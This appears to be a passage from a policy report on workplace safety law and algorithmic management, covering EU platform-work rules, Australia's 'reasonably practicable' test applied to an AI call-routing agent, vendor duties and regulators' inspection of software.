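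The deadlines for review and correction can conflict. A platform must correct a decision that infringed someone's rights within two weeks of making it, but it also has two weeks to reply to a request for review. Read literally, this means that a courier who asks for a review on the tenth day after a decision might receive the reply on the twenty-fourth, ten days after the correction was due.

### One courier, classified two ways

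Suppose a courier slips on ice while hurrying to meet the 25-minute deadline. Over the next week, they turn down several orders, and the app lowers their ranking and recommends suspending their account. Which law protects them depends on whether they have an employment relationship.

| Article | Protection | Employed courier | Self-employed courier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | Limits on personal data | Yes | Yes |
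| 8 | A say in the data protection assessment | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | Information about the systems, and portable ratings | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | Human oversight, and a human decision on suspension | Yes | Yes |
| 11 | Explanations, written reasons and review | Yes | Yes, except for "business users" |
| 12 | Safety duty and ban on undue pressure | Yes | No |
| 13 and 14 | Consultation or notice about new systems | Yes | No |
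| 20, 22 and 23 | Private communication channels and protection from retaliation | Yes | Yes |

If the courier is an employee, the platform should have assessed whether the 25-minute deadline was safe in winter and consulted workers about it. An inspector could ask to see that assessment and treat the deadline itself as a breach. If the courier is self-employed, the directive doesn't require anyone to consider whether ice makes the deadline unsafe. The courier can still find out that refusals lowered their ranking, and can insist that a person decide on the suspension and give reasons for it.

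The exception for business users weakens even that position. It refers to a 2019 EU regulation that protects businesses that reach customers through online platforms. A self-employed plumber who finds clients through an app seems a fairly clear case of a business user, but a courier is a less clear case if the app sets the fee, the deadline and the route. Business users lose the review rights in Article 11 and must rely on the 2019 regulation, although Article 10 still requires a human to decide on their suspension.

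Australia's general duty avoids most of this problem because it protects contractors as well as employees. A platform in Sydney that directs a courier's work would owe the courier a safety duty in either case. In the EU, self-employed couriers may benefit indirectly when a platform sets safer deadlines for everyone, but a platform could also set different deadlines for employees and self-employed couriers.

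### The presumption of employment

Because so much depends on employment status, the directive makes it easier for people to prove that they are employees. Under Article 5, a courier first points to facts that suggest the platform directs and controls their work, such as an app that sets the fee, tracks the route and penalises refusals. The law then presumes an employment relationship unless the platform proves otherwise. The actual working arrangement counts for more than the courier's label in the contract.

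Shifting the burden of proof is useful because the platform holds most of the evidence. A courier may suspect that the app punishes couriers for refusing jobs but cannot see its rules, which the platform can examine in full. Article 21 also requires governments to let courts order platforms to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information.

The presumption leaves each member state's definition of an employee unchanged, and the directive contains no common list of the facts that indicate control. The same courier could therefore be an employee in one member state and self-employed in another. The presumption applies only to periods from 2 December 2026, so it cannot help a worker who was injured before then.

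Two other exceptions are important for safety. Member states do not have to apply the presumption in social security cases, so an injured courier could have to argue about their employment status again if accident insurance is part of that system. Member states also do not have to apply it in criminal cases, so where breaking safety law is a crime, a prosecutor might have to prove without the presumption that the courier was an employee.

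The European Commission estimates, according to Simet and Bacciarelli, that platforms wrongly classify about one in five platform workers as independent contractors. If so, even a presumption of employment that worked perfectly would leave many people outside Article 12, because they really are self-employed under national law. A platform might also respond by loosening its control so that fewer people qualify as employees. Fewer workers would then have safety rights, but couriers' health could still improve if they became free to refuse orders and choose their own pace.

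For workers who do qualify, employment status may protect health more than the safety assessment does. In a survey of about 1,000 platform workers in Paris and Bordeaux, also cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, respondents earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. Over half said that at least once in the previous year they had gone a whole day without a decent meal because they lacked money. Workers this poor have good reason to work through exhaustion or injury, even if the app's deadlines are generous. A minimum wage and sick pay would address this directly.

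Subcontracting could undermine the presumption. A platform may hire a fleet company, which then employs the couriers or treats them as self-employed. Article 3 requires governments to give these couriers the same protection as people who contract with the platform directly, where appropriate by making both companies liable. Germany's upper house of parliament, the Bundesrat, wants to go further and require food-delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support such a ban on subcontracted labour in *Employees without Employers*. Under a ban, an inspector would at least know which company has to change an unsafe deadline, though the ban would also affect fleet companies that treat their couriers well.

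### Who enforces which part

Data protection authorities enforce the data protection aspects of Articles 7 to 11. They can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, which is the maximum under the EU's general data protection law. Each country chooses the body that enforces Article 12 and sets the penalties, which must be "effective, dissuasive and proportionate".

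A platform could therefore face a much larger fine for failing to explain a suspension than for setting a deadline that injures people. Data regulators have shown they will use their powers. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to fire drivers. The fine came before the directive's deadline, so it presumably rested on existing data protection law.

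Dividing enforcement between authorities also means that each may lack expertise it needs. A data protection authority may understand how a ranking works without knowing whether 25 minutes is a safe delivery time, while a labour inspector may have the opposite problem. The directive requires the authorities to cooperate and exchange information from their inspections. It also requires governments to make technical expertise in algorithmic management available to those who check employment status. How well this works will depend on staff and budgets, which the directive leaves to each country.

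### Which countries have acted

Member governments approved the directive in October 2024 with no votes against, although Germany abstained. Two years later, most had not written it into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*.

Italy's Legislative Decree 208/2026 took effect on 2 December and presumes employment until the platform disproves it, according to NT+ Lavoro's *Piattaforme, subordinazione fino a prova contraria* (2026). NT+ Lavoro's *Lavoro su piattaforme digitali* (2026) reports that the decree also extends safety duties to automated monitoring, algorithmic pressure and harassment. Zazoom's *La direttiva europea sulle piattaforme digitali e un colpo al potere dell'algoritmo* (2026) adds that the decree covers both employed and self-employed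 platform work. The new safety duties may not protect the self-employed, however, because the EU directive applies some rules to everyone and others only to employees.

Slovakia requires platforms to notify the National Labour Inspectorate of their activity and supply data such as the number of workers, their income and their working time, according to Teraz.sk's *Digitálne platformy čakajú prísne pravidlá, prezident podpísal zákon* (2026). The inspectorate will therefore know which platforms exist and can look for signs of excessive hours before anyone complains.

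Estonia relies more on individual workers to challenge their status. Under the government's bill, a courier who thinks they are really an employee can demand a suitable contract. If the platform refuses, the courier can go to a labour dispute committee or a court, where the platform must prove that the courier is independent. Tähismaa (2026), in *Valitsus*, quotes the responsible minister, Erkki Keldo, as saying that Estonia would adopt the directive in minimal form. *Новые требования к платформам не пугают Bolt и Wolt* (2026), in the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости, reports that the platforms Bolt and Wolt expected no serious changes to how they operate. If the platforms are right, few Estonian couriers will become employees or gain the protection of Article 12.

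Lithuania's parliament approved its changes on 1 December by 93 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, according to its press release, ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*. The law passed on time, but 15min's *Nuo sausio* reports that the changes apply only from January, which is about a month late.

Among the other countries, Malta and Cyprus already have laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia meet parts of the directive (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten countries had finished consultations or published plans. Eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law by 1 December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

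France's delay is partly due to the government having to reverse its own policy, a legal presumption that registered platform workers are independent. Thoughts of European's personal blog post *Zero for 27* (2026) quotes the labour minister, Jean-Pierre Farandou, as doubting that parliament could vote on a bill before its session ends in February 2027. A presidential election follows in April.

Bills in Finland and Greece show that late laws may also be weak. Finland's government submitted its bill on 5 November, according to Tiedonantaja's *PAM tiukkana esityksestä alustatyölaiksi* (2026). Demokraatti's *Wolttikuskien oikeusturvaa parantava laki lausunnoille* (2026) reports that an earlier draft applied the presumption only in the work of public authorities and did not bind platforms directly, and that two union confederations formally dissented from it. The directive also applies the presumption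 in official proceedings and does not reclassify everyone automatically, so the draft's limit is a smaller departure than it may seem.

The Greek unions' complaint is more directly about safety. They argue that their government's bill leaves freelance couriers without cover for workplace accidents and forces them into court to prove they are employees, according to ERT Open's *Delivery* (2026). The directive permits the lack of accident cover, because Article 12 excludes the self-employed. Forcing couriers into court is harder to justify, because the directive requires governments to make the presumption of employment easy to use.

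### What happens in late countries

In a country that has missed the deadline for implementing the directive, a courier cannot rely on it directly against a platform. *Zero for 27* explains that people can invoke an overdue directive against the state but not against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but they cannot rewrite a statute that contradicts it. The courier could sue the government for damages, though this would probably take years.

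Existing law still gives couriers some protection. General data protection law applies directly in every member state, and national safety law protects any courier a court recognises as an employee. Spain's Supreme Court decided in 2020 that couriers for the delivery app Glovo were employees. In the same year, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised people who missed shifts, even if they were ill or on strike. Courts can therefore act without the directive, but in each case somebody had to bring a claim and wait for the result.

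The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice. It first sends a letter of formal notice, and in similar cases in September it gave governments two months to reply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). The Court can eventually impose fines. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers.

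Governments often miss deadlines despite the threat of fines. *Zero for 27* counts 5,902 missed deadlines out of 20,076 between 2012 and 2023, or nearly three in ten. A government that expects a political fight over platform work may reasonably prefer a fine several years later to having that fight now.

### Extending the rules to every workplace

The directive protects an employed courier whose app sets the pace of work but not a warehouse picker whose scanner does the same, because coverage depends on the type of business rather than the level of risk. Many of the roughly 7% of EU workers under physical platformisation have ordinary jobs in transport and logistics.

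In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management covering workplaces generally. It wanted rules similar to the directive's, including limits on the use of data, information for workers and human decisions on matters such as dismissal. The Commission can refuse such a request but must give its reasons. Earlier in December, the Commission had begun consulting employers' organisations and unions about a planned Quality Jobs Act, which might also cover algorithmic management.

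Employers' groups such as BusinessEurope object that existing law covers this software. They point to the Framework Directive, data protection law and the EU AI Act, and argue that another set of rules would add costs and legal uncertainty. A small shop that buys rostering software might have to write assessments and explanations that it has no staff to prepare.

The objection is fairly strong for safety. A warehouse must already assess the risks of its pick rate under the Framework Directive, so extending Article 12 would mostly make that duty more explicit. The ban on undue pressure would be new, but nobody yet knows what it means. If job quality in western EU countries depends on labour market institutions, stronger worker representation could help more than another assessment.

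The objection is weaker for transparency and human review. A picker may have no clear right to know how the software weighs speed against errors, or to have a person with real authority reconsider a warning. Extending these rights would give safety representatives information they need to challenge an unsafe target. The cost to small firms is a problem, but legislators could reduce it by requiring software suppliers to provide most of the explanation, or by applying the fullest duties only where software sets the pace of work or disciplines people.

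Employers could also ask the EU to wait for evidence from platforms. The Commission must review the directive by 2 December 2029, but because so many countries are late, it may have only a year or two of experience from some of them. National governments do not have to wait for the review. Greece's bill, for example, combines the platform rules with broader rules on the use of AI in the labour market.

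## What is reasonable when the AI is bought in and keeps changing

The general duty in Britain and Australia requires only what is "reasonably practicable", unlike the EU's ban on undue pressure. This test is fairly easy to apply to a conveyor guard, since the business can inspect the guard and find out what a better one costs. It is harder to apply to AI that a business rents from another company, cannot inspect, and may find changed without warning.

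A business must still do a good deal to meet the test. It can rarely excuse itself by saying it did not understand the model, because it can usually see how the model affects its staff. The law is weaker on companies that make AI. Australia's duties on designers and suppliers cover machinery, substances and structures, and may not extend to software that runs on someone else's servers.

### What the test measures

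Section 18 of Australia's model Act lists the same five matters as the New South Wales law: likelihood, severity, knowledge, available controls and cost. Under Safe Work Australia's *How to determine what is reasonably practicable* (2013), a business first works out what it could do, and then how much of that is reasonable.

The test is objective and compares a business with a reasonable one in the same position, so a firm gets no allowance for managers with unusually poor computer skills. A court also considers only the knowledge and controls available at the time. A firm does not become guilty because someone invents a better safeguard a year after an accident, but because the duty is continuous, it must keep up as knowledge and controls improve.

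A control counts as available if someone sells it or could manufacture it. Read literally, a software setting that the vendor does not offer could still be "available" if a programmer could write it. In practice, whether the business had to pay for the setting would usually depend on the cost.

The control must also be suitable, which means that it works, is practical, and does not introduce new and higher risks.

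A firm's own finances do not affect what is reasonable. According to Safe Work Australia, a business that cannot afford a control the test requires should stop the activity that creates the risk. With AI, that activity is presumably the particular use of the software, so a struggling call centre might have to change how it routes calls but would not have to close.

### How much cost is too much

A business can reject a control because of its cost only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 English Court of Appeal case about a miner killed by a collapse. According to CASCAIDr's summary (2017), the Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to secure the roof and sides of every underground road that miners travelled along, unless this was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith described weighing the risk against the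 sacrifice in money, time or trouble. The owner escaped liability only by showing a gross disproportion between them, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

Suppose a control costs *C* and prevents harm valued at *H*. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the control is justified if *C* is less than *H*. The safety duty requires it unless *C* is greater than *k* × *H*, where *k* is well above 1.

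Neither *Edwards* nor section 18 gives a value for *k*. Britain's HSE, in a checklist on cost-benefit analysis, cites a 1980s nuclear inquiry that used a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and 10 for high risks to the public. Safe Work Australia gives no figure, but says cost will almost never excuse a business from using an available and suitable control if death or serious injury is at least moderately likely.

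In Britain the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, while in Australia the prosecutor has to prove that the business could have. Missing logs of what the software did therefore weaken the employer's defence in Britain and the prosecutor's case in Australia.

EU law is less clear about cost. The Framework Directive does not mention reasonable practicability, and its preamble says that safety "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations". The European Commission therefore took Britain to court, arguing that the British qualifier excused employers too easily. It accepted that no workplace can be free of risk, but thought that employers should remain responsible for almost any harm. Britain replied that its employers had to show that the burden of a precaution was grossly disproportionate to the risk, and that its courts ignored an employer's financial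 position.

The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007). It held that the directive does not require employers to be liable without fault, and that the Commission had not shown how the qualifier weakened the duty itself. The ruling is narrow because it rests on that failure of proof and does not decide how much weight employers may give to cost. Since Britain has left the EU, the ruling probably matters most to Ireland, whose safety statute uses the same phrase.

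The directive lets member states excuse employers for "unusual and unforeseeable circumstances" beyond their control. An unannounced software update may be beyond an employer's control, but it is not unusual.

### A call centre that gets only the hard calls

Suppose an Australian call centre buys an AI agent that answers every call, resolves the easy ones and passes the rest to staff. Staff are then left with only the harder calls, a risk that Safe Work Australia's 2026 guidance on AI warns about.

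The centre employs 50 people, who take hard calls one after another at about ten minutes each. Managers consider a cap that would require the agent to give a worker a five-minute routine call after five hard calls in a row. Staff would then spend 5 of every 55 minutes on routine calls, so the centre would need 55 people to handle the same number of hard ones. At $80,000 per person, the five extra staff would cost $400,000 a year.

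The firm should subtract what the cap saves, including the costs of illness and staff turnover. Suppose each case of stress-related illness costs the firm $30,000 in sick leave and cover, and each resignation costs $20,000 in recruitment and training. Each illness also costs the worker $100,000 in suffering, treatment and lost earnings, which the firm does not pay.

| What the cap prevents in a year | Net cost to the firm | Harm to workers avoided | Cost divided by harm |
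| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 illnesses and 8 resignations | $150,000 | $300,000 | 0.5 |
| 1 illness and 4 resignations | $290,000 | $100,000 | 2.9 |
| Half an illness (one every two years) | $385,000 | $50,000 | 7.7 |

In the first case the firm should adopt the cap, which even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. In the last case the cost is probably grossly disproportionate, but the firm must still look for something cheaper. It could give people a few minutes off the phones after an abusive call. It could also tell callers at the start that they are talking to AI, since Safe Work Australia warns that customers may become more abusive if nobody tells them.

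The middle case shows what "gross" adds to the test. The cap costs nearly three times as much as the harm it prevents, so a firm that only compared costs with benefits would reject it, but the safety duty might well require it.

The arithmetic is useful because it shows how much depends on the number of illnesses prevented, which is the figure the firm is least likely to know. The firm could learn more by trying the cap with half its teams for a few months and comparing their sick leave and resignations with those of the other teams, but the results would be rough because so few illnesses would occur in that time. A court would not decide the case by this calculation, and might not accept $100,000 as the value of avoiding an illness.

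The firm also has some choice of controls. It could move people between the phones and email instead, if that gave them as much relief for less money. But imposing the cap without hiring anyone would not be suitable, because callers would wait longer and arrive angrier, which could make the hard calls worse.

### What the firm knew

Now suppose the cap really would prevent three illnesses a year, but the firm does not have the table. Whether it has broken the law depends partly on what it knew and what a reasonable call centre would have known.

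If the firm installed the agent in 2023, it had little official guidance on AI to consult, so it could probably defend starting without a cap. Failing to check on its staff afterwards would be harder to defend, because anyone who runs a call centre knows that angry callers are tiring and that easy calls give people a rest.

This defence is much weaker if the firm installed the agent in August 2026, even if nobody there had read the guidance that Safe Work Australia published the month before.

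A firm has actual knowledge once its team leaders report that people are crying after their shifts and sick leave has doubled. It may not know how many illnesses a cap would prevent, but it knows enough to try one. Waiting for a proper study would be hard to justify when a trial is cheap and reversible.

Finally, suppose the firm did everything right at first. It tested the agent, consulted staff and found that people rarely got more than five hard calls in a row. In March the vendor changed the model without telling anyone. The agent began resolving more calls itself, and staff got runs of 12 hard calls. The managers did not know about the update, but the firm's call records showed the longer runs, and a weekly chart would have revealed them within days. A court could reasonably conclude that the firm ought to have known about them.

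### Whether ignorance excuses

The hazard at the call centre is a long run of difficult calls. Managers can count those calls, so in most cases they do not need to know why the model classes one caller as difficult and another as easy, just as factory managers can measure noise without knowing which bearing has worn out.

A firm has a better excuse when the effects are hidden too. For example, the agent might start sending the most abusive callers to the three people who are best at calming them down. Those three would have a miserable time, but the average across the centre would look normal, so a firm that checked only averages would miss the problem. Once one of the three complained, the firm would have to look at individual workloads, but whether a reasonable firm would have done so earlier is debatable.

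Testing will also miss some behaviour. A business probably doesn't have to foresee the exact sequence of events that hurts someone, as long as it could foresee the kind of risk. In the warehouse, anyone could predict that an AI agent relying on repair records would sometimes rely on a wrong one, even if nobody could tell which false record would lead it to restart the conveyor with a technician's hand inside.

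Safe Work Australia's guide recommends a risk assessment when a business is uncertain how a hazard might injure someone. A firm that cannot predict how its software will behave is in that position from the start, so its uncertainty is a reason to take more care.

In effect, the test requires monitoring, and how much depends on how quickly and how badly the software could hurt someone. The call centre can monitor the effects for a few weeks and adjust, because stress usually builds up over time. The warehouse needs a physical lock that the agent cannot override, because a single failure could crush someone's hand.

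Vendors' updates are harder to control because a business cannot prepare for changes the vendor doesn't announce. The business can ask for a contract term requiring notice of updates, stay on a fixed version until it has tested the next one, or try the update on one team first. If the vendor refuses all of these, the business still has to decide whether the software is safe enough for the work.

The model Act does not expressly require a business to be able to switch its software off. But if the risk is serious, it is hard to see how a firm could justify being unable to do so. A change to a work process counts as available if it is feasible, and it is usually feasible to go back to an ordinary queue.

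An off switch may not be enough to protect the call centre's workers. Suppose the centre employed 150 people before it bought the agent and now employs 50. Switching the agent off would send every call to those 50, which could harm them more than the agent does. A better fallback might be a simple program that mixes easy and hard calls, and a message offering to call customers back. The firm should plan this before it cuts staff, because the fallback will cost much more afterwards.

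Ignorance excuses a firm mainly when a reasonable business in its position could not have found out about the risk, for example because the vendor hid a defect whose effects cannot be detected until someone is ill. If a firm cannot monitor a system at all, this test probably requires it to keep that system away from work that could seriously hurt people.

A fair objection is that software records so much that a prosecutor can nearly always find a warning in the data after an injury, including one that no sensible manager would have looked for. A dental practice that buys rostering software cannot analyse it as a bank could. The objective test helps a little because it compares the practice with a business in the same position, but the practice is still left unsure how much checking is enough. In Safe Work Australia's national review, industry groups and safety professionals both asked for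 practical guidance on what "reasonably practicable" means.

New Zealand offers businesses more certainty. According to the New Zealand Government's *Major overhaul to health and safety laws passes final reading* (2026), a business that follows an approved code of practice for a risk can be confident that it has met its obligations for that risk. In most of Australia, a code is only evidence of what a business should have known and done. The New Zealand approach would suit small firms that use ordinary software, but it suits fast-changing AI less well because a firm could follow a two-year-old code while its own records showed people were getting hurt.

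### What directors have to do

Company officers, such as directors, owe a separate duty of due diligence under section 27 of the model Act. They must keep their knowledge of safety up to date and understand the risks of the business. They must also make sure that the business has the resources and processes to control those risks and act on reports of hazards, and check that these resources and processes are used. An officer can be found guilty even if the company is not convicted.

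A director should know that an AI agent decides who gets which calls, and should make sure that somebody measures the effect on staff and has the authority to change how calls are assigned. The director does not need to know how a neural network works, or whether 12 hard calls in a row is too many. If the board sees a monthly report on waiting times and cost per call but never asks about sick leave, its members may have failed in their duty even though none of them knew that anyone was ill.

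During the national review, some unions and safety professionals asked for stronger measures to make officers understand and perform this duty. New Zealand's government, by contrast, says of its reform that it wants directors to concentrate on governance and leave daily management to others. That division is sensible for questions such as how to stack a pallet, but less clearly so for AI, where changing one setting can alter the working day of everyone in the building.

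### Sharing the duty with clients and vendors

Suppose the call centre works for a bank. The bank's contract penalises the centre if customers wait more than two minutes. A software company supplies the agent, builds it on a general-purpose model from an AI developer, and decides which calls count as hard. The centre controls only staffing, breaks and whatever settings the software company lets it change.

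The bank and the centre both have some influence over the workload, and each must use it. For example, the bank could allow longer waits while the centre tries the cap. Because section 46 requires them to coordinate, neither can assume the other is dealing with the problem. Industry groups and safety professionals told the national review they wanted more guidance on contract chains like this one.

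Section 16 largely prevents the centre from relying on a contract that gives the vendor control of the settings. Under that section, a business's influence includes any it would have had "but for an agreement" meant to remove it. If the centre could have kept control of the settings but signed it away for a discount, the law treats it as still having that control.

The section helps less when a large AI developer offers every customer the same terms and a small firm cannot negotiate them, because the contract has not taken away anything the firm would otherwise have had. The firm can still choose whether to use the product and for which tasks, so most of its responsibility probably attaches to that decision.

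A business can also rely on experts to some extent. Safe Work Australia's example is a licensed rigger who has sole control of a crane lift. Everyone else on the site may have to trust the rigger, but they should first check that the rigger has the skills, licence and systems to do the job safely. Australia's High Court took a similar view in *Baiada Poultry v The Queen* (2012). It overturned a poultry company's conviction over a death that happened while contractors were working, because the jury had not properly considered whether relying on those contractors was enough.

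This defence is weaker for an AI vendor than for a rigger. The vendor may be expert in resolving calls cheaply but know nothing about stress, and no licence certifies that it understands stress. The call centre should ask whether the vendor has tested how the agent affects the people who take the remaining calls. If the vendor has tested only accuracy and customer satisfaction, the centre has no expert opinion on safety to rely on.

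### Whether designers' duties reach software

Vendors can often fix a problem more easily than their customers can. A software company that designed its product to limit consecutive hard calls would protect staff at every call centre that bought it. The model Act's upstream duties apply the same logic to machinery, requiring its makers and suppliers to keep it free of risks so far as is reasonably practicable. Designers must also carry out any necessary tests and pass on safety information.

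However, these duties apply only to plant, substances and structures. The Act defines plant to include machinery, equipment, appliances, containers, implements and tools, their components, and anything fitted or connected to them. Software is clearly not a substance or a structure, but it may be plant, depending on the product.

| Product | Do the upstream duties apply? |
| --- | --- |
| Software that controls a robot arm | Almost certainly, because it is part of a machine |
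| Call-routing software on the centre's own computers | Possibly, if a court accepts it as a tool or as part of the equipment |
| The same software as an online service | Doubtful, especially for the supplier |
| A general-purpose model underneath that service | Very doubtful, unless someone builds it into a machine |

The supplier's duty is also harder to apply to online services. Under the model Act, a supply takes place when possession of a thing passes to the customer, and a call centre that uses a program on the vendor's servers never takes possession of anything. The designer's duty does not depend on a supply, so it may cover such a program, but the program would still have to count as plant.

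A general-purpose model is harder still to fit into this scheme. The Act covers plant that a designer could reasonably expect people to use at work, which certainly includes a model sold to businesses. But the duty mainly protects people who use a product for the purpose it was designed for, and a general-purpose model has no particular purpose. Its developer could not test it for every job in the economy. It makes more sense to put the duty on the company that turned the model into a call-routing product, because it knows what the product is for.

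Safe Work Australia says more confidently, in its guidance on AI, that designers of AI and digital technologies have duties under the model laws. (The published sentence tells them to design products "with risks", presumably meaning "without".) The guidance does not name a section or distinguish a robot from an online service, and it does not bind a court. A court might still agree with it, because the definition of plant is not exhaustive and the Act aims to give people the highest level of protection that is reasonably practicable.

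The drafting of the New South Wales amendment suggests that legislators did not think software already counted as plant. If they had, they would have had less reason to write a new definition for algorithms and AI and apply it to the businesses that use them. The new duty also does not increase vendors' responsibility.

Section 19 of the Act may reach vendors more easily. It requires every business to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its work does not put other people at risk. Writing and releasing an update is work by the software company's engineers, and the call centre's staff are among the other people it could harm. This argument does not depend on whether the update is plant. No court appears to have tested the argument on an AI vendor, and a vendor with no staff or offices in Australia would be difficult to prosecute.

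A clearer solution would be to add software to the upstream duties. Western Australia offers a partial precedent for an upstream duty on something intangible, because it already places a duty on businesses that provide health and safety services. That duty might already apply to a company whose software assesses workers' fatigue. Both the Western Australian and New South Wales duties received mixed reviews in the national consultation. Participants also disagreed about whether AI needs extra safeguards, although industry, regulators and government wanted updated definitions in the regulations.

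### The proposed duty for crowd platforms

Australian governments are considering whether the model Act leaves similar gaps for people who use crowd platforms, and whether to add a duty on the operators. Safe Work Australia (2026) opened a consultation on these questions on 1 April 2026. Crowd platforms are websites or apps where workers bid for jobs and clients choose among the bidders, often negotiating the terms directly. On on-demand platforms, such as food delivery apps, algorithms assign the work.

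ANMF's *Improving work health and safety for workers using crowd platforms* (2026), a submission by Australia's largest nursing union, lists unsettled points of law. It is unclear whether the platform's operator is a PCBU (a person conducting a business or undertaking), whether a carer who found a client through the platform is "at work" in the operator's business, and whether the client has duties, particularly in a private home. The carer may even be the main duty holder, just because they signed up as a contractor. The terms of the care platform Mable, for instance, make workers responsible for their own safety policies.

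The union argues that such platforms do much more than introduce people to each other. Platforms that rank workers by how quickly they respond give workers a reason to always be available. ANMF members report tolerating violence, racism and sexual harassment from clients because they fear a bad review. These are a union's accounts of its members' experiences, so they cannot show how common the problem is. But the incentive is plausible, and it resembles the one that leads drivers to accept rides they think are unsafe.

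ANMF wants a duty that depends on how much influence and control the operator has, whatever the worker's contract says. At a minimum, operators would have to:

- warn workers about hazards they know of, or could reasonably foresee, in a client's home
- let workers raise safety concerns without harming their ratings or future work
- make sure that workers can get training and safety equipment.

HIA (2026), the housing industry's association, opposes a new duty in its submission. It argues that the general duty is already broad enough, and that a second one would duplicate it and cause confusion. It also notes that the consultation paper contains no evidence that crowd platforms cause accidents. HIA would prefer national guidance on how the existing duties apply, according to how much influence and control each party has.

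The two sides therefore agree that more control should bring more responsibility, but disagree about whether the current law already achieves this. HIA is right that the evidence on injuries is thin, but this may be partly because nobody is sure who should record them. Guidance could help operators who accept that they have a duty, but it would do little about those who deny it, since only a court or a parliament can settle whether they have one.

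If a duty is based on control, an operator could shrink its responsibilities by claiming to control less. The law would need to define control by what the ranking system does in practice. The same approach could later apply to AI vendors, who also shape the work of people they have never hired.

Safe Work Australia's members will consider recommendations based on the consultation responses. The ministers responsible for workplace safety would have to agree to any amendment to the model Act, and each jurisdiction would then have to enact it.

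## How safety regulators inspect and enforce

Safety regulators can enter a workplace, demand its records and order it to change how it uses software, but they have little experience of using these powers on algorithms. No regulator appears to have penalised a firm for an AI system under a general safety duty. The closest attempt was a $60,000 citation that Washington State issued to Amazon in 2022 over the pace of its warehouse work, which a judge later dismissed. Much larger fines have come from narrower laws on quotas and personal data, because regulators can prove a breach of those laws more easily. As supporters of safety law point out, it already has inspectors with strong powers, but there are few of them, and most of what they know about proving a case comes from machines, chemicals and heavy lifting.

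### What an inspector can demand

Under Australia's model Act, an inspector can enter a workplace at any time without the owner's consent. The inspector can examine anything there, take measurements, run tests, and require people to produce documents, answer questions and give reasonable help. People cannot refuse to answer on the ground that the answer might incriminate them, but a prosecutor generally cannot use the answer against them.

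British inspectors have similar powers under section 20 of the 1974 Act. American inspectors have a weaker right of entry, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that an employer can insist on a warrant.

Inspectors' powers should cover software without any new law. A log of pick rates is a record like any other, and a manager who knows the password can give reasonable help by logging in. New South Wales had to amend its law before union officials were entitled to that kind of help, but inspectors already were.

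Records that a vendor holds are harder to obtain. An Australian regulator can demand information in writing from anyone likely to have it, but it can do little to compel a software company with no staff or assets in the country. It can instead press the warehouse to get the records from the vendor. A warehouse that cannot obtain the history of its own pick rates will struggle to show that it was monitoring the risk.

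### Examining an algorithm

An inspector would rarely need to read a program's source code. Records of what the software did, and of what happened to the people it managed, are more useful and much easier to interpret. In the parcel warehouse, an inspector might ask for these:

| Record | What an inspector could learn from it |
| --- | --- |
| History of the target settings | Who raised the pick rate, when, and whether anyone assessed the risk first |
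| Logs of each worker's picks and pauses | Whether people reach the rate only by skipping breaks |
| Warnings, and how often supervisors override them | Whether anyone really reviews the software's decisions |
| First-aid, injury and sick-leave records | Whether injuries rose after the target did |

A low override rate is ambiguous. If the system proposes 1,000 warnings in three months and supervisors cancel two, the warnings may be accurate, or the supervisors may approve everything they see. The inspector could compare 50 random warnings with the maintenance log. If ten went to people whose conveyor had jammed that day, the supervisors are not checking the warnings before approving them.

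Comparing targets with injuries is harder, because a single site has few injuries. Suppose the warehouse raised its rate from 270 to 300 items an hour in July, and strain injuries rose from 8 in the six months before to 14 in the six months after, with staff working the same total hours. Even if the risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a rise at least this large about one time in seven. If ten similar warehouses made the same change and their injuries rose from 80 to 140 in total, chance would be a very poor explanation. The inspector would still have to rule out other causes, such as the Christmas rush or many new staff.

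A regulator does not always need this comparison, because the duty concerns risk, and an ergonomist can assess that risk from how often people lift, how far they reach and how long they rest. But when a firm contests the case, its lawyers will ask whether the pace of work injured anyone.

### The American general duty clause

The United States has a general duty too, but it is narrower than the British and Australian ones. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are causing, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, uses this general duty clause where it has no specific rule. When an employer contests a citation, OSHA has to prove four things:

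1. A hazard existed at the workplace.
2. The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
3. It was likely to cause death or serious physical harm.
4. A feasible measure would have removed it or materially reduced it.

The second requirement makes it hard to act against new hazards, because an industry may take years to recognise what a new kind of software does to people. The third excludes most psychosocial harm, so an American inspector could not use the clause against software that only makes people anxious. The fourth requires the regulator to identify a workable solution. This is easy for a missing guard, but for a pick rate OSHA would need evidence that a slower pace or more rest was feasible and would have made a material difference.

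OSHA also has no detailed rule on ergonomics, the design of work to fit people's bodies. It issued one in late 2000, and Congress repealed it a few months later. Cases about repetitive work and its pace therefore depend on the general duty clause.

### The federal cases against Amazon

In January 2023 OSHA cited Amazon under the clause after inspecting warehouses in Florida, Illinois and New York (OSHA, *Federal safety inspections at three Amazon warehouse facilities find company exposed workers*, 2023). OSHA described the wider investigation as its largest enforcement effort on ergonomics. By late 2024 there were ten cases, and trials were due to begin in January 2025.

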